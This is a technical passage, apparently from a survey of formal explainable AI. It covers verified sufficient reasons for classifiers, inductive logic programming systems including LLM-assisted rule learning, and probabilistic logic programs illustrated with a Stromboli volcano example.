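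Ignatiev and colleagues capture the difference with a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which states what to change, to what value, and which other features must stay as they are. Their algorithm first finds a CXp and a changed input that gets the other class. It then computes an AXp for the changed input, always including the changed features. The other features in that AXp are the ones that must stay as they are. The algorithm took a median of half a second for boosted trees. A more exhaustive method, which lists all the closest inputs that get a different class, ran out of time on 428 of the 3,755 predictions.

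How much the guarantee covers depends on the model. For boosted trees, an average of 58% of features could take any value without undoing the change. For neural networks, only 17% could, and in 22% of cases the guarantee covered only the single changed input. An extra optimization step raised the 17% to 22% and lowered the 22% to 12%.

### Larger networks

For images, researchers usually weaken the definition by limiting how much the pixels outside the reason can change, rather than letting them take any value. A set of pixels is a distance-restricted sufficient reason if, with those pixels fixed, the prediction stays the same whenever each remaining pixel changes by at most a small amount ε from its original value. This lets researchers use existing tools for proving that a network is robust to small disturbances, but larger changes to the remaining pixels may still alter the prediction.

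Deletion is slow on images because it tests pixels one after another. Testing each pixel independently and deleting all those that pass would be faster but unsound. In the lender's model, x1 and x3 each pass on their own, but deleting both leaves only x2, which is not enough. Choosing a good order for the tests is also circular, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

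FAME does not need to consider pixels in a particular order in its main phase. It computes an upper bound on how much each pixel could help a rival class, and adds up these bounds. If the total is too small for any rival to overtake the predicted class, FAME can free the whole batch of pixels at once. It then repeats the calculation while limiting how many of the remaining pixels may vary together, which tightens the bounds and often frees more pixels. Because the bounds are conservative, the resulting reason is sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. A slower, exact method called VeriX+ can then remove these.

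With the final VeriX+ step included, FAME gave smaller reasons than VeriX+ alone on three of four small networks and slightly larger ones on the fourth (333 pixels against 313). These results are more mixed than the consistent reduction that Boumazouza and colleagues report. FAME was faster on all four networks, though by only about 1% on one.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* instead shrinks the network by merging neurons that behave alike, and widens its outputs into ranges that enclose those of the original. Any set of features that is sufficient for the small network is then provably sufficient for the original, which is not true of an ordinary surrogate. If a set is not sufficient for the small network, it may still be sufficient for the original, so the algorithm tries again with a slightly larger network.

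FaVeX, the method of De Palma and colleagues, reuses work from one test in the next, and has handled the largest networks in these studies. The table shows average results, with ε measured on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness):

| Network | Image | ε | Method | Time per image | Pixels in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | Handwritten digit, 784 pixels | 0.1 | FaVeX | 21 seconds | 71 |
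| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digit, 784 pixels | 0.05 | FAME with VeriX+ | 34 seconds | 114 |
| ResNet-2B, with five convolutional layers | Colour photo, 1,024 pixels | 2/255 | FAME | 32 minutes | 548 |
| Seven layers, 17.2 million parameters | Handwritten digit, 784 pixels | 0.25 | FaVeX | 74 minutes | 457 |
| Seven layers, 17.2 million parameters | Colour photo, 1,024 pixels | 16/255 | FaVeX | 109 minutes | 733 |

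The rows differ in ε and hardware, so they show the scale of the problem better than they compare the methods. The last two rows are averages over only three images each. In another configuration of FAME, the average reason for ResNet-2B was even longer, about 783 pixels.

On the biggest network, many pixels are in the reason only because the verifier ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues first used the standard definition, which keeps a pixel fixed unless the verifier can prove that freeing it cannot change the prediction. This took four hours per digit and seven hours per photo. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those reasons was there because of a timeout. Their revised definition lets undecided pixels vary while the verifier tests the others, which makes more counterexamples possible. The reason for a digit then contained 457 pixels on average, of which the verifier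 found a change that altered the prediction for 207 and could not settle 249. Their method finds sufficient reasons for a network of this size, but cannot show that they are minimal.

### The distance to language models

One obstacle to applying these methods to language models is size, since models with billions of parameters are at least a hundred times larger than the largest network in the table. De Palma and colleagues chose feedforward networks partly because verifiers handle them well, and the largest had been trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. They expect other architectures to need further advances in verification, and text to need substantial changes to the methods because it consists of discrete words.

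*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proved that basic verification problems for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, solving them takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. These problems, such as whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, concern texts of any length. Finding a sufficient reason for a prompt of fixed length is an easier problem, so the theorem does not rule it out, but no method in these studies comes close to finding one for a large model.

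Some researchers have settled for narrower guarantees. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates transformers with weighted automata, which are much simpler machines, and obtains guarantees for a restricted architecture. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check claims about circuits, which are small parts extracted from a transformer. For example, a solver can check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared range. The paper doesn't aim to verify whole language models. Nobody can currently get a sufficient reason for a large language model's decision to refuse a loan application.

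### Long reasons

A reason that includes 457 of a digit's 784 pixels barely explains the prediction. Reasons can be this large partly because the definition is so strict that one unusual counterexample among billions of inputs is enough to require another feature.

Heuristic explainers such as Anchors and SIS need less computation because they sample inputs instead of covering all of them. But when Bassan and colleagues checked the explanations from these two methods, most were not sufficient, so someone who relied on them would often wrongly believe that the features in the explanation guaranteed the prediction.

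A probabilistic version of the definition makes the compromise explicit. A set S is a δ-sufficient reason if fixing its features preserves the prediction with probability at least δ when the remaining features vary at random:

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

If all eight combinations of features in the lender's model are equally likely, the model approves three in four people with a steady income. With δ = 0.75, {x1} is therefore a reason for approving the applicant with all three advantages, whereas the strict definition also requires x2. However, {x1} also fits people whom the model refuses. The reason also depends on the assumed probabilities, so two analysts with different data could give different reasons for the same decision.

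Probabilistic reasons are also harder to compute, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For example, the model approves an applicant with a steady income, arrears and a guarantor, (1,0,1). The chance of approval is five in eight with nothing fixed, but falls to one in two when the arrears are fixed. An insufficient set may therefore contain a smaller sufficient one, so deleting features in a single pass no longer guarantees a minimal reason. Finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

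*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this difficulty does not arise for global explanations, which average the probability over all inputs. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, finding a minimal global reason takes polynomial time even for a neural network. A global reason would help a regulator who wants to know which features a scoring system relies on in general, but it would not tell a customer why they were refused.

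### Many reasons

When a prediction has several sufficient reasons, showing only one can mislead. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) compute all of them for finite automata, which read a word one letter at a time and accept or reject it. Anyone can trace an automaton's steps, but the trace does not show which letters mattered. For example, one of their automata accepts every five-letter word with "b" as its third letter, so that letter alone is a sufficient reason for accepting "bbbbb". Someone following the trace could conclude that the first two letters are the reason, because the automaton is already in an accepting state after reading them.

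To summarize all the reasons, they use formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of AXps that contain it. Another of their automata rejects the word "accc". This rejection has two AXps, one consisting of the first and second letters and the other of the first and fourth. The first letter therefore scores 100%, the second and fourth 50% each, and the third zero. Changing the first letter to "b" is indeed enough to get the word accepted, but if the first letter stays the same, both the second and fourth must change.

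Cuartas Granada and colleagues call this measure unbiased, and it removes the influence of the deletion order, but it also discards information about how features combine. In the lender's model, each of the three features appears in one of the two AXps, so each scores 50%, even though the guarantor alone is enough for approval and the income alone is not. For a prediction with few reasons, listing them all would be better. The attribution is more useful when the list is too long to read, provided the solver can complete the list.

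Another way to choose between reasons is by the model confidence they guarantee. An ordinary AXp guarantees only the class, so it can cover both inputs that the model classifies with high confidence and inputs close to the decision boundary. In an example from *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, a boosted-tree model was 98% confident in its prediction about a person. The AXp had five features, including age and occupation, and covered inputs for which the model's confidence was only 51%. A different reason with six features guaranteed a confidence of at least 89%.

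To find such reasons, the solver computes the lowest confidence among all the inputs that a candidate reason covers. The algorithm deletes a feature only if this minimum stays above a chosen threshold. For one class in a spam dataset with 57 features, average guaranteed confidence rose from 52% to 89% under the strictest threshold, while the average reason grew from 13 to 19 features. Depending on the dataset and class, between 1% and 34% of predictions had a reason that was as short as the one the ordinary algorithm returned but had a stronger guarantee. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* thus gives a practical basis for choosing between minimal reasons, which the basic definition lacks.

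### Impossible inputs and meaningless features

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. Suppose the lender records an income as steady only if the applicant has no arrears. The input (1,0,0) is then impossible, but the solver will still use it as a counterexample, so the reason has to include x2. The same problem affects CXps, which may describe a change that nobody could make.

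The remedy is to give the solver constraints that describe which inputs are possible, much like the integrity constraints of an abductive program. With the rule that a steady income implies no arrears, {x1} becomes a sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several studies that do this, including one that extracts the constraints from data. However, learned constraints may rule out a combination that is missing from the data only because it is rare, and the guarantee then fails for applicants with that combination.

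Constraints for images would be much harder to write, because nobody can state in a formula which arrangements of pixels look like a photograph of a real object. Distance restriction partly solves this by considering only inputs close to an existing image. But the pixels still aren't meaningful. A person would explain that a digit is a 4 because of its open top, and a list of fixed pixels contains no such concept.

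De Palma and colleagues partly answer this with an example from only one image of a digit. The full reason covered too much of the image to be informative, but the pixels for which the verifier had found counterexamples showed a recognizable way to turn the digit into another. A person still had to recognize the shape. A sufficient reason is always expressed in the model's inputs, so people can understand it only if they understand those inputs. "Steady income" and "no arrears" already mean something to an applicant, so these methods are much better suited to credit scoring than to image recognition.

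## Learning readable rules from examples

Whereas a sufficient reason explains a single prediction, inductive logic programming (ILP) learns general rules, which a person can read and criticize before anyone applies them to a new case.

An ILP system starts from background knowledge B, which is a logic program, together with positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It searches for a set of rules H that satisfies two conditions:

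- Together with B, the rules entail every positive example (B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺).
- Together with B, the rules entail no negative example (B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, illustrate the task with a family of nine people. If their separate facts about fathers and mothers are merged into one relation, the background knowledge is:

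```
parent(i,a).   parent(a,b).   parent(a,c).   parent(b,d).
parent(b,e).   parent(c,f).   parent(c,g).   parent(f,h).
```

The system has to learn what makes someone a grandparent. It receives seven positive examples, including `grandparent(i,b)`, and eight negative ones, including `grandparent(a,b)`. Copying the seven positive examples as facts would fit all the examples but wouldn't apply to any other family. Many ILP systems therefore look for the shortest program that fits, and some allow only variables in the rules, not the names of individuals.

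### Learning from failures

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, describe an ILP system called Popper, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system generates a program, tests it against the examples, and turns each failure into constraints on what it may generate next. For the family above, the loop could go like this:

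1. `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(W,Y).` Under this rule, anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a parent. It covers all seven positive examples, but it also covers the negative example `grandparent(a,b)`, so it is too general. Every generalisation of the rule would cover that example too, so the system prunes them all.
2. `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).` This rule also covers `grandparent(a,b)`, so the system prunes its generalisations. It misses `grandparent(i,b)` as well. Adding conditions to a rule cannot make it cover an example that it misses, so the system prunes its specialisations too.
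3. `grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).` This rule covers all seven positive examples and none of the negative ones, so the system returns it.

The correct rule is a specialisation of the first one, with W and Z as the same person, so pruning specialisations after the first failure would have removed the correct rule.

Cropper and Morel define generality by the form of the rules. A rule C₁ generalises a rule C₂ if some substitution θ for its variables turns C₁ into a part of C₂ (C₁θ ⊆ C₂). They prove that this kind of pruning never removes a correct program. Popper tests short programs first, so that the program it returns is as short as possible. It would start with `parent(X,Y)`. Its failure also rules out the first rule in the list, which generalises it because replacing Z with Y and W with X turns that rule into `parent(X,Y)`.

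If a rule covers no positive examples, like `parent(X,Y)` here, longer programs that contain it can also be pruned, because the rule would contribute nothing to them. The exception is programs whose rules call one another. For instance, a rule that finds the last element only of one-element lists covers none of the examples if they are all longer lists, but a recursive program that removes elements one at a time until one is left needs that rule.

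Pruning is necessary because the number of possible programs grows very fast. Suppose the learner may use h predicates in conclusions and b in conditions, each with at most a arguments, and each rule may have up to v variables and m conditions. If C(x,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from x, the number of possible rules is at most

R = h·vᵃ · [C(b·vᵃ, 1) + … + C(b·vᵃ, m)]

and the number of programs with up to n rules is C(R,1) + … + C(R,n). With only `parent` in the conditions, four variables and two conditions per rule, there are 2,176 possible rules and almost 2.4 million programs of one or two rules. Many of these differ only in the names of their variables, and Popper skips such duplicates.

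The user also narrows the search by declaring which predicates the rules may contain. Some systems need more guidance, such as Metagol, which takes templates like `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`. The correct grandparent rule is this template with the predicate names filled in, so a user who supplies the template has already provided most of the answer.

### Rules with exceptions

The original Popper could not learn rules containing `not`, so it could not learn the "unless" conditions that legal and ethical rules often need. Negation complicates pruning because broadening an exception narrows the whole program. *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention* (2023) extends Popper to handle negation by requiring each predicate to appear either only positively or only negatively, and by reversing the direction of pruning for the negative ones.

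Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, take a different approach, in which an example describes all or part of a solution rather than a single fact. In their illustration, someone flips three coins twice. Coin 1 lands on heads both times, while coins 2 and 3 each land once on heads and once on tails. ILASP learns:

```
heads(X) :- coin(X), not tails(X).
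tails(X) :- coin(X), not heads(X).
```

These rules let any coin land on either side, including coin 1, which has never landed on tails. With only the first flip as an example, ILASP would have returned three facts recording the result, because they are shorter than the two rules. If the user adds a negative example to say that coin 1 never lands on tails, ILASP adds the fact that coin 1 lands on heads.

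ILASP can also learn preferences. It learned from a traveller's choices between journeys that the traveller's priorities were, in order, to avoid walking through high-crime areas, to take few buses and to walk short distances. The drawback of this expressiveness is that ILASP lists every permitted rule before it starts searching. Law and colleagues acknowledged that none of the versions available in 2020 worked well with large sets of possible rules.

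The FOLD family of algorithms gives up the guarantee of a shortest program to run faster. FOLD starts with a rule that has no conditions and repeatedly adds the condition that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. When no further condition helps, it swaps the remaining positive and negative examples and calls itself to learn what the leftover negatives have in common, which becomes an exception to the rule. In the earlier example of birds that fly, once FOLD has chosen `bird` as a condition, the only negative example left is a penguin, so the swap produces the exception for penguins. FOLD can swap again within an exception, which produces exceptions to exceptions.

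*FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) added a setting that controls when the algorithm stops adding conditions to a rule and starts looking for exceptions. On census data about people's incomes, the algorithm took about ten minutes and produced hundreds of rules when it had to eliminate every negative example before looking for exceptions. When it could start looking once there were at most half as many negative examples as positive ones, it produced 13 rules in about ten seconds. A person could check 13 rules but is unlikely to check hundreds, so this setting largely determines whether the result is readable in practice.

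### Rules as the model and rules as a surrogate

Learned rules can serve as the model itself. Wang and Gupta, for example, use s(CASP) to make each prediction from their rules and to justify it. Rules can also serve as a surrogate for an opaque model. Their value then depends on their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the model.

*Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) applies an early surrogate, LIME-FOLD, to XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It varies the features of a case at random, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to find the features that mattered most. Shakerin and Gupta ran LIME on every row of ten public datasets of at most 704 rows each. They kept only the features LIME picked for each row, labelled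 the rows with the model's own predictions, and used FOLD to learn rules from the result. Under one of the rules for heart disease, chest pain of the asymptomatic type indicates the disease unless none of the patient's major vessels is narrowed.

LIME-FOLD's rules had an average accuracy of 91%. Aleph, an older ILP system, reached 85% on the original data and 87% on the data that LIME had filtered. LIME-FOLD was also 10 to 225 times faster than Aleph, depending on the dataset.

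However, these scores do not establish fidelity, because Shakerin and Gupta do not separately report how often the rules agreed with XGBoost. The test cases had also been through LIME, so to use the rules in the same way on a new patient, a doctor would first need the model's prediction and LIME's explanation of it. The case for a surrogate of boosted trees has also weakened since 2018. Solvers can now compute an exact sufficient reason for one prediction in a fraction of a second, and Wang and Gupta found FOLD-R++ competitive with XGBoost in accuracy. If readable rules predict about as well as the trees, a company could use the rules instead.

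Images are harder because an ILP system needs statements as input, not pixels. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, obtained such statements from the internal activity of neural networks. They trained three image networks to tell normal faces from collages with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. For each network, they also trained small detectors to locate these parts from its internal activity. A program then recorded which parts were above or to the left of others, and Aleph learned rules from 100 images, chosen to include those that were hardest for the network to classify.

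For the network VGG16, Aleph learned that an image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and a third part above the nose. On 1,998 images, this rule agreed with the network 99.6% of the time. For the other two networks, AlexNet and ResNeXt-50, agreement was 99.05% and 99.75%.

These high fidelity figures do not show that the networks reason as the rules do. All three networks classified more than 99% of the images correctly, so any rule that solved the task would have agreed with them almost as often, even one written without examining a network. A better test would check whether the rule makes the same mistakes as the network. Rabold and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept. They chose the three concepts by hand and did not study whether people understand the rules.

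### Mislabelled examples

The definition of the ILP task assumes that every label is correct. Suppose someone wrongly records `grandparent(b,c)` as a positive example, although b and c are siblings. The correct rule doesn't cover this example, so a learner that must fit every example could add a second rule that makes people the grandparents of any sibling who has children. This rule covers none of the remaining negative examples. Mislabelling a positive example as negative does more damage. If `grandparent(a,d)` were among the negative examples, Popper would treat the correct rule as too general and prune it.

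*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) adapts Popper to tolerate such errors. A more recent system, MaxSynth, minimises the sum of the program's size, its false positives and its false negatives, according to *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025). The correct grandparent rule has three literals (its conclusion and two conditions) and makes one error on the mislabelled data, so its total is 4. The program with the extra rule about siblings makes no errors but has seven literals, so its total is 7. MaxSynth would therefore keep the correct rule despite its one error.

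ILASP uses a similar score, in which the user can give each example its own penalty. If every penalty is 1, an exception that takes one extra condition to write is worth adding only if it corrects at least two examples. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a single customer with unusual circumstances from a typing error. This is a particular concern for systems that learn moral principles from judged cases, because a rare case may show where a principle stops applying. Raising the penalty for examples that experts have checked would help, but someone has to decide which examples should get a higher penalty.

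*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) criticises MaxSynth and similar systems for not letting users state how much noise they expect. Its own method lets users do this and attaches probabilities to the rules it learns.

### Predicates that nobody supplied

An ILP system can only write rules in the vocabulary it has. If the family's background knowledge contains `father` and `mother` but not `parent`, the shortest definition of a grandparent in those terms takes four rules, one for each combination of father and mother. By the formula above, there are more than 200 trillion programs of up to four rules.

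In predicate invention, the system creates the missing concept itself. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), a survey, uses the same family relations as an example:

```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
```

This program has 7 literals instead of 12. But the system does not identify `inv` as "parent", so the reader has to work that out. This is easy here but much harder when invented predicates are defined using other invented predicates.

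*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent and name predicates. Given a few positive and negative examples, the model proposes definitions in Prolog. Prolog runs each definition on some of the examples and lists the results for positive and negative ones separately, so the model can revise a definition that doesn't distinguish them. After at most three rounds, Aleph learns a rule using the new predicates. Useful predicates go into a pool for later tasks.

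The test was to learn nine kinds of poker hand from three predicates, which stated the cards in a hand and the suit and rank of each. The table shows how often the system learned the correct rule, averaged over seven language models where one was involved:

| How new predicates arose | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| None (Aleph alone) | 0% |
| Language model, unchecked | 58% |
| Language model, reviewing its own proposals | 73% |
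| Language model, checked by Prolog | 80% |
| Language model, checked by Prolog, but without the pool | 67% |

Aleph failed even on "one pair" because the rule must require the two cards of equal rank to be different cards, and the three predicates cannot express this. Aleph is a weak baseline, since it cannot invent predicates and a programmer could have supplied the missing comparison in one line. The experiment does show that a language model can often do this part of the programmer's work. The pool helped most with hands that combine earlier concepts. For example, it raised success on the straight flush by 31 percentage points, because the model could reuse the pool's predicates for "all the same suit" and "consecutive ranks". Success fell by 9 points on the plain flush, which required no earlier concept.

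Meaningful names make the rules easier to read but can also hide mistakes. The rule for one pair was `one_pair(A) :- has_duplicate_rank(A)`, which is also true of a full house. No negative example ruled it out, because Yu and colleagues drew the negative examples for each hand only from lower-ranked hands, and no hand below one pair contains two cards of the same rank. The rule defines "at least a pair", which a reader relying on its name would not notice.

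### Language models that propose whole rules

*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's loop but has a language model generate the programs. In each round, the model proposes three candidates and Prolog tests them. If none succeeds, the model receives a report on the best candidate, including examples it got wrong. If a candidate covers some positive examples and no negative ones, the system keeps that candidate's good rules and asks the model to cover the remaining positive examples.

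Benterki and colleagues compared this with the original Popper on 30 tasks from Popper's own benchmark, which include list-processing programs, game rules and robot strategies. To find out whether the models relied on the meaning of names such as `parent`, they ran every task again with names like `p1` and `p2`:

| Generator | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with meaningless names |
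|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's own | 30 | 6.8 | 82 seconds | Not tested, as names do not affect it |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.7 | 334 seconds | 2.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 398 seconds | 2.5 |

The models solved most tasks in the first round and needed less preparation than Popper, which also requires limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules. But the models took much longer and are not guaranteed to find a program if one exists.

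"Solved" means only that the program fitted the examples provided. One task, which was to trace what the pointers in a computer program may refer to, had no negative examples. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. GPT 5.4 Pro found a correct rule but then damaged it while trying to shorten the program, and the shortened version still passed. Prolog could not detect either problem because it can check a program only against the given examples.

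Every task remained solvable with meaningless names, which is good evidence that the models did not depend on the names, although the names saved them some work. It is weaker evidence that the models induced the rules from scratch, because the benchmark was public and a model might recognise a familiar task from its structure. When Yu and colleagues tried to disguise poker by replacing the names for suit and rank with labels such as X₁ and X₂, the model immediately recognised the game. They had to present the hands as trains, the cards as cars and the suits as shapes before the model mistook the task for a well-known puzzle about trains. They checked this by asking the model what it recognised, so even this result relied on the model's own report.

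In *Hypothesis Frontier*, Batzoglou (2026) tested models on problems with meaningless names. Each problem consists of several small worlds whose objects have properties P and Q and relations R and S. The model must find one formula that picks out the labelled objects in every world. A program checks each formula on every object, tries to repair the errors with small edits, and shows the model the best formula so far and its remaining mistakes. Over up to six rounds, this raised average success from 4.7% to 29.0% on 300 problems. On 64 deliberately difficult problems, with a different set of models that included newer ones, average success rose from 29.9% to 59.4%. In all nine comparisons, the method beat repeatedly asking the same model the original question, by 6 to 25 percentage points.

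These success rates are far below the 100% that Benterki and colleagues report. The gap suggests that Popper's benchmark is now so easy that it can't distinguish between strong systems. It does not prove that familiarity explains the perfect scores, because the problems differ in more than their names.

Batzoglou also found that formulas that classified every training object correctly were often bloated, because the models had treated each world as a special case instead of finding what the worlds had in common. An automatic simplifier shortened many of these formulas without changing their answers on the training worlds, but most of the shortened formulas did no better than the originals on new worlds.

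## Probabilistic logic programs and probabilistic abduction

Rules learned from noisy examples are seldom right every time, and neither are the rules that experts write. A probabilistic logic program allows for this by attaching probabilities to the outcomes of rules as well as to facts. Azzolini and colleagues give an example about Stromboli, an Italian volcanic island where two geological faults cross:

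```
eruption:0.6 ; earthquake:0.3 :- sudden_er, fault_rupture(X).
sudden_er:0.7.
fault_rupture(southwest_northeast).
fault_rupture(east_west).
```

The semicolon means "or", and `sudden_er` stands for a sudden release of energy under the island. Under the first rule, if energy is released and a fault ruptures, the result is an eruption with probability 0.6, an earthquake with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.1. The energy release has a probability of 0.7, and both faults are certain to rupture.

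### How worlds determine a probability

The distribution semantics, which Taisuke Sato proposed in 1995, defines what such a program means. To find the probability of an eruption, a computer could follow the definition literally:

1. It replaces X with the name of each fault, so the first rule becomes two rules, one per fault.
2. It lists the worlds. Each of the two rules has three possible outcomes and the energy release has two, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 worlds.
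3. It multiplies the probabilities of the choices in each world, because the semantics treats the choices as independent.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which there is an eruption.

In symbols, P(q) = Σ P(w), where the sum runs over every world w in which the query q is true. An eruption happens in five worlds, all of which include the energy release:

| Outcome at the southwest–northeast fault | Outcome at the east–west fault | Probability of the world |
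|---|---|---|
| Eruption | Eruption | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252 |
| Eruption | Earthquake | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| Eruption | Neither | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.042 |
| Earthquake | Eruption | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| Neither | Eruption | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.042 |

The total probability is 0.588, compared with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for a single fault. Each fault therefore adds a separate chance of an eruption. A programmer who believed the second fault made no difference would have to write the rule differently.

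The choices are independent, but the rules can make events depend on one another. In this example, an eruption and an earthquake both require an energy release, so an earthquake is evidence of a release and raises the probability of an eruption from 0.588 to 0.706.

ProbLog, the language of the one-line example about Ana's arrears, uses the same semantics but attaches probabilities only to facts. This is a minor restriction, because a programmer can express an uncertain rule as a certain rule with an added uncertain condition. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Cozman and Mauá, 2017) gives the example of an upward movement that succeeds unless there is a disturbance, which is a probabilistic fact with probability 0.1.

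### Several answers to one "why"

Suppose now that the ruptures are uncertain too, with probability 0.5 for the southwest–northeast fault and 0.4 for the east–west fault. The probability of an eruption falls to 0.3276. If the volcano does erupt and someone asks why, the program can supply several different answers. Azzolini and colleagues compare three:

| Answer | Content | Probability together with the eruption | Probability given the eruption |
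|---|---|---|---|
| Best proof | Energy was released, the southwest–northeast fault ruptured, and this led to an eruption | 0.21 | 0.641 |
| Most probable world | All of the above, and the east–west fault did not rupture but would have led to an eruption if it had | 0.0756 | 0.231 |
| Most probable rupture pattern | The southwest–northeast fault ruptured and the east–west fault did not | 0.126 | 0.385 |

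Azzolini and colleagues report the joint values from the third column, although for the rupture pattern their formula divides by the probability of an eruption. The difference matters if the result is read as a diagnosis, because 0.385 is the probability that the pattern is right given that the eruption has happened.

The best proof contains only the choices needed to derive the eruption. The only other proof, through the east–west fault, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168. A world, by contrast, specifies every choice in the program, including the outcome of a rule that did not apply because its fault did not rupture. Even the most probable world therefore has a low probability, and in a program with hundreds of uncertain facts it would be a long list of mostly irrelevant statements.

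The most probable rupture pattern can mislead about an individual fault. Given an eruption, there are three possible patterns: only the southwest–northeast fault ruptured (0.385), both faults did (0.359), or only the east–west fault did (0.256). The east–west fault did not rupture in the most probable pattern, but it did in the other two, which have a combined probability of 0.615. A geologist deciding whether to inspect that fault would do better to use this combined probability than the most probable pattern.

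Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, propose instead that an explanation should make the outcome more probable. In the Stromboli example, this criterion favours the east–west fault, whereas the best proof uses the southwest–northeast fault. Both calculations are correct and use the same program. Learning that the southwest–northeast fault ruptured raises the probability of an eruption from 0.328 to 0.487, while learning that the east–west fault ruptured raises it to 0.504. The increase is larger for the east–west fault because the likelier southwest–northeast rupture remains another possible cause of an eruption.

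Vasileiou and colleagues also take the listener into account. In one example, a system's knowledge base contains a and the implication from a to b, while its user accepts the implication but believes that a is false. To make the user accept b, the explanation has to add a and withdraw the user's belief that a is false. When the system has only uncertain information about the user's beliefs, it looks for an explanation that makes the outcome more probable from the user's point of view and is unlikely to conflict with the user's other beliefs. For instance, a resident of Stromboli who felt the fault rupture mainly needs to hear about the energy release.

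All of these answers are lists of choices, and a list does not show how the choices produce the outcome. A tree in the style of s(CASP) would do this for the best proof:

```
eruption holds, because
    sudden_er holds (probability 0.7), and
    fault_rupture(southwest_northeast) holds (probability 0.5), and
    the rule for this fault results in an eruption (probability 0.6).
```

The tree adds little here because the argument has one step. It is more useful in the networks for which Kimmig and colleagues designed ProbLog, where a proof that two genes are connected may be an unordered set of a dozen links. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* shows that the system finds its proofs by building a search tree, so the order of the steps is available. But that tree also contains every dead end, and a reader would want only the successful branch. The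 reader should also know that multiplying the numbers along the branch gives the probability of this proof, 0.21, not the probability of the eruption.

### Overlapping proofs and decision diagrams

The two proofs of the eruption have probabilities 0.21 and 0.168, which add up to 0.378, but the probability of the eruption is 0.3276. The sum is higher because it counts twice the worlds in which energy is released, both faults rupture, and either rupture alone would have caused the eruption. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.0504, which equals the difference.

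The error can be much larger. In the ProbLog paper's example network, a direct link from c to d exists with probability 0.9, and a detour through e exists with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the two gives 1.3, which cannot be a probability. Counting the detour only in worlds where the direct link is missing gives the correct value, 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.94.

With many interlocking proofs, it becomes difficult to separate them by hand. ProbLog and the system of Azzolini and colleagues use binary decision diagrams for this. Such a diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the uncertain choices, in which every path ends in 1 if the query is true and in 0 if it is false. A simplified diagram for Stromboli asks three questions:

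1. Is there an energy release? If not, the path ends in 0.
2. Does the southwest–northeast fault rupture and cause an eruption? If so, the path ends in 1.
3. Does the east–west fault rupture and cause an eruption? The path ends in 1 if it does and in 0 if it does not.

Every world follows exactly one path, so no world is counted twice. The computer works backwards from the last question. If the answer to a question is yes with probability π, and its "yes" and "no" branches have the values p₁ and p₀, the question's value is π·p₁ + (1 − π)·p₀. The value of the third question is therefore 0.24, the second 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.468, and the first 0.7 × 0.468 = 0.3276.

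Once a diagram exists, this calculation is fast, because it visits each question only once. Building the diagram can take much longer, since its size can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. No method is likely to avoid this in every case, because computing the probability of a query is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, which theorists believe are harder than problems of deciding whether a solution exists. For example, if every probabilistic fact has a probability of 0.5, all worlds are equally likely, so the probability of a query is the share of worlds in which it holds, and finding it means counting those worlds.

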